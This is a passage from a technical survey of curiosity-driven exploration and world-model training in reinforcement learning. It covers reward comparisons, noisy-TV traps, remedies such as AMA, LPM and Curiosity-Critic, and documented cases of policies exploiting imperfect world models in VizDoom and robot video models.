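This saving doesn't count the 5 million steps of exploration. For a single task, exploring first took 5.5 million steps in total, against 3.1 million for ordinary training. If a second task in the same world benefited equally, exploring first would take 6 million steps for both tasks, slightly fewer than the 6.2 million for ordinary training. It would save about 2.6 million steps on each further task. Keller and colleagues tested only one Craftax task, so this calculation assumes that one set of exploration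 data can serve several tasks, as the walker results suggest.

The figure of 6.2 is also approximate because it comes from comparing the final score of an agent that always took its preferred action with a smoothed training curve of another agent that still acted partly at random.

Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up succeeded in Craftax, a game with long chains of achievements, because its episodic and lifetime memories complement the world model's own memory. This explanation is uncertain because the episodic memory in their implementation covers only 15 imagined steps, and many chains in Craftax take much longer. The reward could equally have helped by discouraging short loops or through its inverse-dynamics features. Removing one component at a time could distinguish these explanations.

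Craftax was also the only setting where one combination had both the highest final score and the largest saving in steps. For the walker with body sensors, R2-Dreamer with RND had the highest score after 200,000 steps, but R2-Dreamer with ICM saved the most steps. The choice between them therefore depends on whether training can run for the full 200,000 steps or has to stop early.

### Is curiosity the best family?

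Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, based partly on rankings in six settings: Craftax before and after practice, and four walker tests. In each setting, they ranked all 24 rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. They then averaged the scores of the four best rewards from each family, using the version of Dreamer that suited that family best. Curiosity averaged 83, entropy 65 and competence 53.

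This procedure favours the larger families. Curiosity had nine rewards from which to pick four, while entropy had only four, so its weakest reward counted too. If there were no real difference between families and each reward kept the same rank in every setting, the best four of nine would score about 77 on average, the best four of eleven about 82, and all four of four exactly 50. Selection alone would then put curiosity 27 points ahead of entropy, more than the observed gap of 18. If ranks varied between settings, selection would produce a smaller gap. Competence came last despite having the most candidates, so selection is unlikely to explain its weakness.

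Another comparison gives the average gain from exploration in nine settings, without selecting the best members of each family. The settings are the walker with body sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three versions of Dreamer. The gain is the improvement over training from scratch for the same number of task steps, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score.

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
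|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | +25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | +23.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | +20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | +19.8% |
| MAX | Curiosity | +18.0% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | +17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | +12.8% |
| CIG | Curiosity | +10.7% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | +0.8% |
| Variant of APT | Entropy | −1.7% |

The entropy family contains both the best reward in the table, Proto-RL, and the worst. Proto-RL leads Never Give Up by only two points, and the nine settings are only three tasks, each run with three world models, so the order at the top could easily change. Curiosity rewards look like the safer choice for a designer who can't test many rewards, because most of them do reasonably well, but the table doesn't support choosing any of them over Proto-RL.

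The low position of APT says little about the original method, because this variant's feature training inflates its own reward.

Extra complexity had mixed effects. Prediction error computed directly on the latent state did better than ICM, which first learns separate features. It did much better than C-TeC, which rewards reaching future states that are hard to anticipate from the current state and action. Disagreement did better than MAX and CIG, although both approximate true information gain more closely. Adding short-term novelty to RND, as Never Give Up does, raised the average by almost four points. These methods also differ in network sizes and other settings, so the comparison can't show why one did better than another.

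A smaller study of driving shows that the ranking of intrinsic rewards can change between tasks in the same world. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared disagreement, RND and ICM in a DreamerV3 agent that controlled a car in the CARLA simulator. The agent explored one town for 500,000 steps. In the zero-shot test, the exploration policy had to drive fixed routes in a second town without a collision or lane violation. For the other tests, the agent trained a task policy for 10,000 steps in the first town. The table shows success rates in the second town.

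| Test | Disagreement | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration policy, no practice | 73.2% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Lane following, after practice | 93.7% | 95.0% | 79.6% |
| Collision avoidance, after practice | 94.8% | 88.8% | 85.0% |

Disagreement's large lead in the first row may be partly due to its reward never being negative. A collision, a lane violation or leaving the road ended the episode, so a reward that is never negative encourages careful driving. Khanzada and Kwon's formulas subtract a running average from the RND and ICM rewards, which makes those rewards negative about as often as positive and weakens the incentive to keep driving. After practice on a task reward, the gap between disagreement and RND shrank to six points in collision avoidance and reversed in lane following.

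### When practice in imagination makes adaptation worse

Training in imagination needs no contact with the environment, so an agent can do a lot of it before it starts practising. Keller and colleagues tested whether more is better by giving task policies 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 training updates in imagination. They then measured how well each policy performed before and after practice in the environment.

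For the walker with images, more updates improved both the immediate score and the score after practice throughout. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the immediate score but lowered the score after practice. At 500,000 updates, the immediate score no longer improved and the score after practice was much lower. These are averages over seven of the best intrinsic rewards, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single one.

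The likely cause is that the world model's errors are unevenly spread. Suppose an agent has often collected wood during exploration but has almost never found iron. Its world model predicts wood collecting well and iron collecting poorly. After 5,000 updates, the policy favors wood but still varies its actions, while after 50,000 it collects wood efficiently and rarely does anything else. When practice begins, most of the new data from this second policy are about wood, so the world model has little from which to learn about anything else. The walker doesn't have this problem, because running involves the same body and ground as every other movement.

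A policy can perform well on the part of the game that the model predicts correctly and still be a poor starting point for finding the rest. The Craftax result therefore doesn't require a policy that exploits errors in the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom controller did. Keller and colleagues attribute the result to a weakness in how DreamerV3 handles long chains of dependent events. A loss of variety in the policy could produce the same pattern, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Resetting the policy just before practice while keeping the world model would be one way to test them.

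The 500,000-update condition also differs from the other two in how its policy was trained. With 5,000 and 50,000 updates, a new policy trained on a finished, frozen world model. With 500,000, the researchers kept the task policy that had been training throughout exploration, while the model was still changing. Some of its poor adaptation could come from learning in earlier, less accurate versions of the model. This can't explain the drop between 5,000 and 50,000 updates.

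At least in Craftax, the best amount of imagined training therefore depends on whether the agent must act immediately or can practise first. A designer who looked only at zero-shot scores would have chosen 50,000 updates, but 5,000 is better if the agent practises afterwards.

### Asking a vision-language model what is interesting

None of the 24 rewards includes information about what people might later ask the agent to do. SENSEI supplies some of that information through GPT-4's judgements of which images are interesting. This could in principle reduce the problem seen in Craftax, where most novel situations have little to do with the achievements.

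Much depends on the instructions GPT-4 receives. In Robodesk, the prompt from Sancaktar and colleagues lists examples of interesting behaviour, such as holding an object, pushing a button and opening the drawer, which the benchmark's tasks also require. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the prompt describes finding items and exploring new rooms as crucial for success. The exploration reward therefore already contains a good description of the tasks, even though the agent never receives a task reward while it explores.

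The researchers therefore tried a version without such hints. GPT-4 first looked at one picture of the desk, described the scene and suggested useful behaviour, then compared images using its own description. This agent touched objects about as often as the original one, and more often overall than Plan2Explore or RND. Task knowledge still entered through the choice of image pairs. The researchers had selected them to contrast interesting images with dull ones, using handwritten rules that cover essentially the whole range of Robodesk tasks. They think that labelling more random pairs would make this step unnecessary, but they didn't test it.

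SENSEI also starts with more experience. GPT-4 compares images from an earlier run of Plan2Explore, which took 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk. SENSEI then explores for the same number of steps again. The comparisons with Plan2Explore count only the second run, so they show that SENSEI directs its exploration better but not that it needs less experience in total.

The interest score is a proxy, and agents trained on it alone learned to raise it without doing the tasks. In a MiniHack task where a key opens a locked room, such an agent often picked up the key, which raised the score, but then didn't search enough to find the door. In Robodesk, an agent trained this way interacted mainly with the buttons, the drawer and one block, all close to the arm's starting position, and mostly ignored the cabinet and the ball. Each score is based on a single image, so an agent can keep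 earning high scores by staying in a scene that GPT-4 rated highly.

Disagreement counteracts this because it fades as the scene becomes familiar, but the two rewards are hard to balance. Sancaktar and colleagues tried six fixed pairs of weights in Robodesk, and none did better than SENSEI's rule, which changes the weights according to the current interest score. When the interest score had a large fixed weight, the agent went back to the drawer, the buttons and the same block. All four settings they tried with changing weights did at least as well as Plan2Explore.

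GPT-4's judgements were also noisy. In Robodesk, its answers for two camera angles agreed on only about 70% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest. In MiniHack, it sometimes refused to rate images of the standard character, perhaps because of the horns on its helmet, so they redrew every character as a tourist. Agents interacted with objects more often when handwritten rules replaced GPT-4, so more accurate judgements would probably improve SENSEI, at least on tasks like these.

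Even if GPT-4 judged images perfectly, SENSEI's reward would still depend on which images it compared. Plan2Explore's arm stretches had happened to move the sliding cabinet and an upright block, and with these images and the handwritten rules, SENSEI focused on the same two objects. When the images came from CEE-US, whose robot had handled objects in more complex ways, SENSEI focused more on the ball, the drawer and a second block. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest repeating the process, with GPT-4 rating images from SENSEI's own exploration before each new round. That could lead to more complex behaviour, but it would also carry forward any preference for scenes that look interesting but don't lead to anything new.

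## Tests of whether randomness traps curious agents

The comparisons so far used control problems, games, driving and a simulated kitchen, none of which were designed to mislead a curious agent. Other researchers have built environments for that purpose. Most of these contain some version of a television that shows random images, and researchers call the difficulty they pose the noisy-TV problem.

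### Why a perfect model doesn't help

Burda and colleagues state the problem for a reward equal to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to the outcome. A perfect model gives every outcome its true probability p, so the expected reward is:

expected reward = −Σ p log p

If the reward is the negative log-likelihood of the next latent state, a model that has fully learned a random transition still gives the agent an average reward equal to the transition's entropy, which further learning can't lower. Suppose a button switches a television to one of 100 equally likely channels. Every press earns ln 100, or about 4.6, so with a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever returns about 460. The agent therefore does better pressing the button than exploring a room of unfamiliar objects that yields 50 in total and then nothing. The same argument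 applies when the reward is the squared error, with variance in place of entropy.

Randomness is not the only cause of lasting errors. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is randomness in the outcome. Bias is error that arises because the model can't represent the right answer, and variance is error from having too little data. More data reduces only the variance, but a prediction-error reward includes all three. An agent can therefore get stuck even in a deterministic environment if its model is too weak or it observes too little of the environment. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for world models in random environments, treats partial observation as a separate source of uncertainty. When two situations look the same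 to the agent, the outcome appears to vary even though each situation has only one.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes state noise, such as a television that is always on, from action-triggered noise, such as a television that the agent operates with a remote control. Some methods can ignore the first kind but not the second.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. They added a television to the nine-room maze in which curious agents usually learned to reach the goal, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The task reward stayed the same, and the curiosity reward used either random or inverse-dynamics features.

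The noisy television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. About three runs per condition are too few to show how often this happens.

### Inverse-dynamics features and a trap in Bank Heist

Inverse-dynamics features can ignore noise that doesn't help a network infer the agent's last action. But if that action was to change the channel on a TV, the new picture is the best evidence of it, so training favors features that encode the picture. The agent can't predict which picture comes next, so the intrinsic reward never fades.

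Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested whether randomness traps curious agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The agents trained on intrinsic reward alone. Agents using inverse-dynamics features or RND did better than agents that predicted pixels when the games lacked this action, but became trapped by the noise when it was available.

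The researchers also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to leave and re-enter repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' new positions or the explosions. It scored higher than an agent whose reward excluded the estimated noise, since a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. The score was therefore a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

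### Why RND can still be drawn to noise

A screen of static can keep RND's reward high, even though RND's target is deterministic, because every image is new to the predictor. RND avoids this problem only if its input excludes the noise or the noise takes so few forms that the predictor can learn them all.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured the effect in a four-room maze of 11 by 11 cells. An extra coordinate took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step in one room and stayed at 0 in the others. Including this coordinate raised the number of distinct cells from 121 to 371.

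An RND agent visited 91% of these cells in 300,000 steps. A goal-conditioned agent, which learns to reach a given target and has no novelty bonus, visited 36%. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room and kept going back even after finding the goal.

The distraction had little effect on task success. Without noise, the RND agent succeeded in 90% of episodes and the goal-conditioned agent in 98%. Noise lowered these rates by about 11% and 8%, respectively. The two agents learn by different methods, so the noise may not fully explain why they spent their time in different places. The goal-conditioned agent cannot replace RND when the task is still unknown, because it needs a goal to pursue.

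### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method estimates the noise and subtracts it. Their aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA, has a network with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and a variance σ² that estimates how random the observation is. For each pixel, the network's loss is:

loss = error² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ²

A high variance makes errors cheaper in the first term but costs more in the second. For a given amount of noise, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error divided by λ. The intrinsic reward, averaged over all pixels, is:

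r = error² − ησ²

With λ and η both set to 1, the two parts of the AMA reward cancel for pure noise. The researchers checked this with pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random pairs, while the AMA reward became equal for both kinds.

AMA agents also explored MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds, almost as well with an action-triggered television as without one. In Mario and Space Invaders, they far outperformed agents with ordinary pixel curiosity when the television was available. But η was 2 in both games, so once the network had estimated the television's noise correctly, watching it gave a negative reward on average. This gave the agents a reason to avoid noise, which helps when the television is useless but could keep an agent away from an unpredictable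 stretch on the only route to a goal.

The variance estimate is also least reliable on unfamiliar data, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge, and a curious agent needs it most there. If the network treats errors caused by too little training as noise, the reward for exploring disappears too early.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Rewarding progress avoids the need to estimate the noise separately. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, in which one network predicts the next observation and another predicts how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is:

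r = expected log error before the update − log error after it

The reward is the drop in the log of the squared error on a transition. If the error falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A fall from 0.003 to 0.001 gives the same reward, so an agent can gain as much by refining good predictions as by correcting bad ones. On pure noise, the log errors before and after are equal on average, so the average reward is zero.

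The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the data contain no information about the network's weights. One assumption is that the noise is equally strong everywhere. A television in an otherwise predictable maze violates that assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

One experiment used a 3D maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward, with ten runs per condition. In one condition a wall showed random pixels, and in another the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, it was slightly behind a method that rewards distance from states earlier in the same episode. LPM visited more positions with the noisy wall than without noise. It is hard to see how the noise could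 have helped, so some differences of this size may be due to chance.

Another experiment compared all the main remedies in a version of the Mountain Car problem that gave the agent a second control. Whenever the agent set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

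| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity went from one of the best rewards to the worst when noise was added, as expected for noise that the agent triggers. Disagreement held up much better, although the agent can waste steps on the noise until its predictors have enough data to agree. LPM beat disagreement by six points, but its results varied by about 15 points between runs, so the test doesn't establish which is better under noise. Without noise, disagreement was clearly ahead.

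Only part of the decline comes from attraction to noise. An agent that set the second control at random would freeze the car about half the time, leaving fewer steps for exploring. AMA's low score without noise also suggests that its settings didn't suit this problem.

The researchers also tested the methods on six Atari games with two extra idle actions that displayed random photographs. LPM had the best results in four of the six. In Space Invaders, its score was 3.9% lower with this noise, while the score of the method that had led without noise fell to zero.

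### Curiosity-Critic and the half-random grid

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared rewards by how accurate a world model each one produced. The environment is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed picture, while those in the right half show a new random picture on every visit. The world model predicts the picture from the agent's position. On a random screen, the best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

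Their reward is the model's current error minus the error expected to remain after training:

r = current error − estimated final error

A second network, the critic, makes the estimate. It learns from the world model's error just after each update. Its task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict. For the random cells, its estimate came within 5% of the correct value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. For the predictable cells, the estimate is too high at first because the error just after an update is still large. In practice, the reward is therefore close to a smoothed measure of recent progress.

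The agent started in the random half, next to the boundary. The table shows the world model's final error on the predictable half, averaged over five runs.

| Exploration | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Random actions | 2.35 |
| RND on the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

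The agent with a prediction-error reward moved to the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there, and its model ended up about as bad as one that guesses 0.5 for every pixel. The two RND agents differed only in RND's input. The one that used the position, which contains no noise, did slightly better than random actions, while the one that used the picture failed almost completely.

One-step progress, which compares the error just before and just after an update, did worse than random actions. A single random picture gives a very noisy measure of progress, and the critic helps by averaging over many visits. Random actions are a strong baseline in this grid, though, because no obstacles separate the two halves.

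Attraction to noise can't explain the whole ranking. The agent rewarded by visit counts did much worse than the one rewarded by RND on the position, even though both rewards measure how unfamiliar a cell is and visit counts don't depend on what the screens show. Bhaskara and Wang left out disagreement because it requires several models, so their table doesn't show whether a critic is better than an ensemble.

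### Gradient-Momentum Coupling and apparent randomness

Progress need not be measured from errors at all. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, measure it from the changes in a network's weights. Their method relies on momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Random outcomes push a weight up on one occasion and down on the next, so their gradients cancel in the average, while a pattern that the network is learning keeps pushing the same way. With g as the new gradient, m as the momentum, s as a scaling factor and d as the number of weights, the reward, called GMC, is:

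r = (1/√d) × Σᵢ |gᵢmᵢ / sᵢ|

In one test, an agent chose which of four groups of images a classifier would train on. The labels in the groups were 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% random. A prediction-error reward led the agent to favour the noisiest group, and the classifier's total loss over training was 23% higher than when all groups were sampled equally. GMC avoided this harm, but its total loss was only 1% lower than with equal sampling.

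The second test had no added noise. In MiniGrid's MultiRoom tasks, an agent must pass through a chain of rooms with closed doors and receives a reward only at the end. It sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, things come into view that a model can't predict from the previous view alone. Turns are easy to recognise by comparing the room's layout in two consecutive views, so inverse-dynamics training favours features that encode the layout.

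ICM, the original method with these features, kept rewarding the agent for turning. Over 50 runs per task, it helped in the tasks with three and four rooms. With six rooms, the ICM agent spent most of its steps turning and had almost no advantage over an agent without a bonus. When Blad and colleagues kept the same features but replaced the prediction error with GMC, the agent solved the six-room task.

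A recurrent world model should be less prone to this trap, because its memory can hold what the agent saw before it turned away. The model can't predict a room the agent has never seen, but that surprise is worth pursuing.

### What purpose-built tests can show

These experiments show that an agent with an unsuitable reward will choose noise over everything else it could learn. They show much less about how often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers decide how strong the noise is and how easily the agent can reach it. In the Atari and Mountain Car tests, the noise is always one action away. In the half-random grid, the noise fills half of the environment, and the agent starts in that half.

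Bank Heist and MultiRoom are better evidence that the problem occurs naturally, but they are not a representative sample. Mavor-Parker and colleagues picked Bank Heist because they had seen the behaviour in recordings of an earlier agent. By contrast, Burda and colleagues didn't observe the effect in their game experiments, and in Keller and colleagues' comparison, plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax. A designer has more reason to worry about lasting randomness that the agent can trigger at will than about randomness in general.

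### Remedies inside a latent world model

Keller and colleagues ran RND, disagreement, inverse-dynamics features and one form of learning progress in Dreamer's imagination. Their main tasks were not built around a source of noise, so the results don't show how well each reward resists it. The experiments with AMA, LPM, Curiosity-Critic and GMC described above all trained policies on real steps, without latent imagination.

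In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested agents in a grid with ice, on which an agent slips at random, and lava, which ends the episode. They first tested a simple agent that kept a table of transitions, then a DreamerV3 agent. Rewarding the simple agent for information gain made it explore the most, but it often slid into lava while trying to predict how it would slip on the ice. Adding a reward for empowerment, which is low where actions have unpredictable results, led to more discoveries per death. The DreamerV3 agent showed the same benefit, but less clearly. With empowerment alone, it never left the area where it started.

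For DreamerV3, Mantiuk and colleagues measured information gain as the divergence between the world model's posterior, which uses the new image, and its prior, which doesn't. This measure does not remove the noisy-TV problem. With the 100-channel television, a perfect prior gives each channel a probability of 1/100, and the posterior identifies the actual one. The divergence is ln 100 on every press, the same as the surprisal, because it measures what the agent learns about the current picture rather than about how the television works. LBS, the reward that did best in the DreamerV2 study, has the same problem because it uses the same divergence.

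The reward would fade if the world model stopped recording the channel in its latent state. The training terms that make latent states predictable encourage this, but image reconstruction discourages it, because information about the channel helps the model reproduce the whole screen. RND depends on the same trade-off when its input is latent states. It resembles the agent that read the screens in Bhaskara and Wang's grid if the latent states record the random pictures, and the agent that read the position if they record only where the agent is.

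Disagreement should be the least vulnerable to noise of the rewards already used with Dreamer, because its predictors can converge on the same average outcome even when the latent state records the noise. In Plan2Explore, however, the predictors' target is an image embedding that changes as the world model trains. The predictors have to keep relearning the average, and the noisy television can become rewarding again until they do.

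## Recorded cases of agents raising their reward without doing the task

Some researchers try to provoke a failure, for example by putting a noisy television in a maze. Others have found failures by accident, sometimes by watching a trained agent. One such case can show that a failure occurs and, if the researchers look closely, how it comes about. It can't show how often the failure occurs, because researchers describe striking behaviour and rarely count the runs without it.

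The cause is also unclear in each case. The world model may predict the environment incorrectly, so that behaviour earns reward in the model's imagined rollouts but fails in the real environment. Or the reward may work as its designers specified but not match what they wanted the agent to do.

### The VizDoom controller that put out fireballs

VizDoom is a research version of the shooting game Doom. In its Take Cover task, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games reaches 750.

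In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber tested whether a controller could learn this task without playing the game. As they had for CarRacing, they trained the networks V and M on 10,000 games of random play. V now compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and M learned to predict both the next frame and whether the player would die, so it could replace the whole game. The controller then trained entirely on sequences that M generated, and its reward was how long it survived in them.

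In early experiments, the controller found a way to survive that doesn't exist in the game. In some imagined games, it moved so that the monsters never shot. When a fireball began to form, the controller made it vanish by moving.

M had learned from random play, so its predictions were reliable only after the kinds of movement that random play produces. Other movements could take M's memory into states it had never reached in training, where it happened to predict fewer fireballs. The evolutionary training method compared controllers only by how long they survived in M, so it favoured any controller that reached such states.

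The controller also had access to M's memory, which no human player has. Of its 1,088 weights, 64 applied to the current frame and 1,024 to this memory, from which M calculated what would happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. The controller could detect that a fireball was about to form and respond with whatever movement changed M's memory in its favour. Removing this access would hurt performance, because the same memory had made the CarRacing agent a much better driver. Dreamer's policies have the same access, since they act on h as well as z.

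Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making M more random. M predicts the next frame as a mixture of several bell curves, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the frame is drawn from them. Each curve's probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two curves, and the one in which a monster starts to shoot has a probability of 10%. That probability rises to 12.9% at a temperature of 1.15, but falls to 1.2% at 0.50 and to about 3 in 10 billion at 0.10. A higher temperature also widens each curve, so fireballs move less predictably.

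The table shows the average score, and the spread between games, for controllers trained at different temperatures, both in M and in the game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

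The controller that put out fireballs is a better example of exploitation than the one in the first row, although the first row looks more extreme. At a temperature of 0.10, M never draws from the curve in which fireballs form, whatever the controller does. Almost any controller therefore gets a nearly perfect score, and training has nothing to select for. The resulting controller scores 193 in the game, about the same as random play at 210, and the difference could easily be chance. By the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a model in which every policy has the same return isn't exploitable, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

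Randomness hinders that exploit, which depends on bringing M's memory to particular values. Each random draw moves the memory away from those values, so movements that extinguish a fireball in one imagined game fail in the next. Dodging still works because the controller can respond to wherever the fireball goes. But too much randomness makes dodging hard to learn too, and both scores are lower at a temperature of 1.30 than at 1.15.

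Scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a designer who relied on them would have chosen 0.10, which had the lowest score in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the game to find that 1.15 was best. The table shows the spread between games, not between repeated training runs, so the lead of 1.15 over 1.00 is less certain than the large jump from 0.50 to 1.00.

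In this case, the model wrongly predicted what the controller's movements would do. The reward was sound, because surviving is the task.

### Exploitation of newer world models

World models have improved a great deal since 2018, but policies still exploit them. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a battle game with ten characters on imagined games of 1,400 time steps, more than 90 times the length of Dreamer's imagined sequences. Playing one of the two sides, the policy won 70.2% of its actual games, so a long imagined game can teach a useful policy. But every attempt to train it further failed. Within a handful of updates, its win rate in the actual game dropped to near zero while its results in the model kept improving, and changing the learning rate didn't help.

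Unlike the VizDoom model at low temperature, this model was good enough to produce a strong policy and became misleading only when training continued. Keller and colleagues' agents also adapted worse after long imagined practice in Craftax, but they may have lost variety in their behaviour. A policy that improves in the model while losing nearly every actual game is much clearer evidence of exploitation than their result.

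Robots trained in video models show the same problem. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model generates a video of a successful grasp, but the robot misses the object. According to the paper, small errors build up because the model uses its own generated frames as input for the next ones. Errors also grow because training changes the policy, whose actions become less and less like those in the model's training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

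Some of a world model's error exists before any policy trains in it. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran weaker and stronger versions of one robot policy from the same starting points in world models and in a conventional simulator. Two of the world models consistently overestimated the policy's success rate, especially for the weaker versions. One likely reason is that such models learn mainly from successful demonstrations. A policy that trains in one of them can therefore be rewarded for actions that would fail, even if it never searches for an exploit.

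Agents don't always exploit errors in their world model. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans actions in a latent world model, compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task where a two-part pendulum must swing upright. The differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short planning horizon helped, as did replanning at every step, which lets the agent correct for prediction errors. The comparison covered only one task, and the model may be less accurate on others.

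A bound in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an idea of how much the horizon matters. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability when it predicts a single step. Let H be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Rearranging the bound gives the largest possible conflict ε, where the model prefers one policy by ε and the environment prefers the other by as much:

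ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

With an error δ of 0.001 and a horizon of 15 steps, ε is about 0.2, out of a maximum return of 15. With the same error and DreamerV3's horizon of 333 steps, ε is about 83, out of a maximum of 333. These are worst cases, and actual conflicts may be far smaller. Still, a model with very small one-step errors can rank policies badly over hundreds of steps.

### Shorter sequences, new data and penalties

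Jiang and colleagues address both sources of error. They start some imagined sequences from recorded moments just before a decisive event, especially where the current policy has failed. If a sequence starts just before a grasp, the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach first. After a first phase of training, they also run the improved policy in the environment and retrain the model on the results.

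WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, starting with a policy that had learned from a single demonstration per task. Every method could use 2,500 attempts in the environment for each group of tasks. WoVR raised the policy's average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. Practising directly in the environment raised it to 44.6%, and WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a fixed video model, raised it to 50.9%. On the longest tasks, WMPO left the success rate at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. WoVR also uses a more accurate video model than WMPO, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing exploitation.

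The improvement carried over to physical robots. On one arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, and on a less precise arm it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks by training each stage from its own recorded starting points. The success rate on a four-stage phone-packing task rose from 30% to 75%. *WoVR+* also changed the policy's exploration in the model to use noise that varies smoothly over a series of actions. Independent random changes to each action make the robot's movements jittery, which makes the model's predictions worse. This is consistent with the VizDoom result because Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the model's predictions, whereas jittery actions are inputs that are rare in the model's training data.

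Another remedy keeps the model fixed and reduces the reward where its predictions look unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to estimate how far a generated video departs from what would actually happen. The estimate, H, lies between 0 and 1, and the policy receives:

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

For an apparent success with H at 0.5, the policy keeps 85% of the reward when α is 0.3 and 50% when α is 1. Training with this reward raised the average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR without its retraining step reached 60.9%. The 2.8-point lead over WoVR is weak evidence, partly because the researchers chose α separately for each group after seeing how different values performed. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 of 40 before this training, a difference that could be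 due to chance.

The estimate H is also a proxy. It combines measures such as image quality and consistent depth, and the researchers acknowledge that these don't guarantee physically correct motion. A policy could learn to produce videos that this network rates highly but that are still wrong.

People can often spot such errors in a world model at a glance. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two imagined sequences, asking which is more realistic, and training the world model to give that one a higher probability. The question has to be about realism because people who judge success may reinforce an error. For example, if the model lets an agent walk through a wall and reach its goal in three steps instead of seven, they may prefer the shortcut.

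RENEW collects comparisons from the parts of the environment where several models disagree most. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 comparisons spread evenly over the maze raised it to 93.2%. A program with access to the correct transitions took the place of human judges. The experiments measured the model's accuracy, but not whether policies trained in the corrected model did better.

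### Skulls, lasers and a doorway

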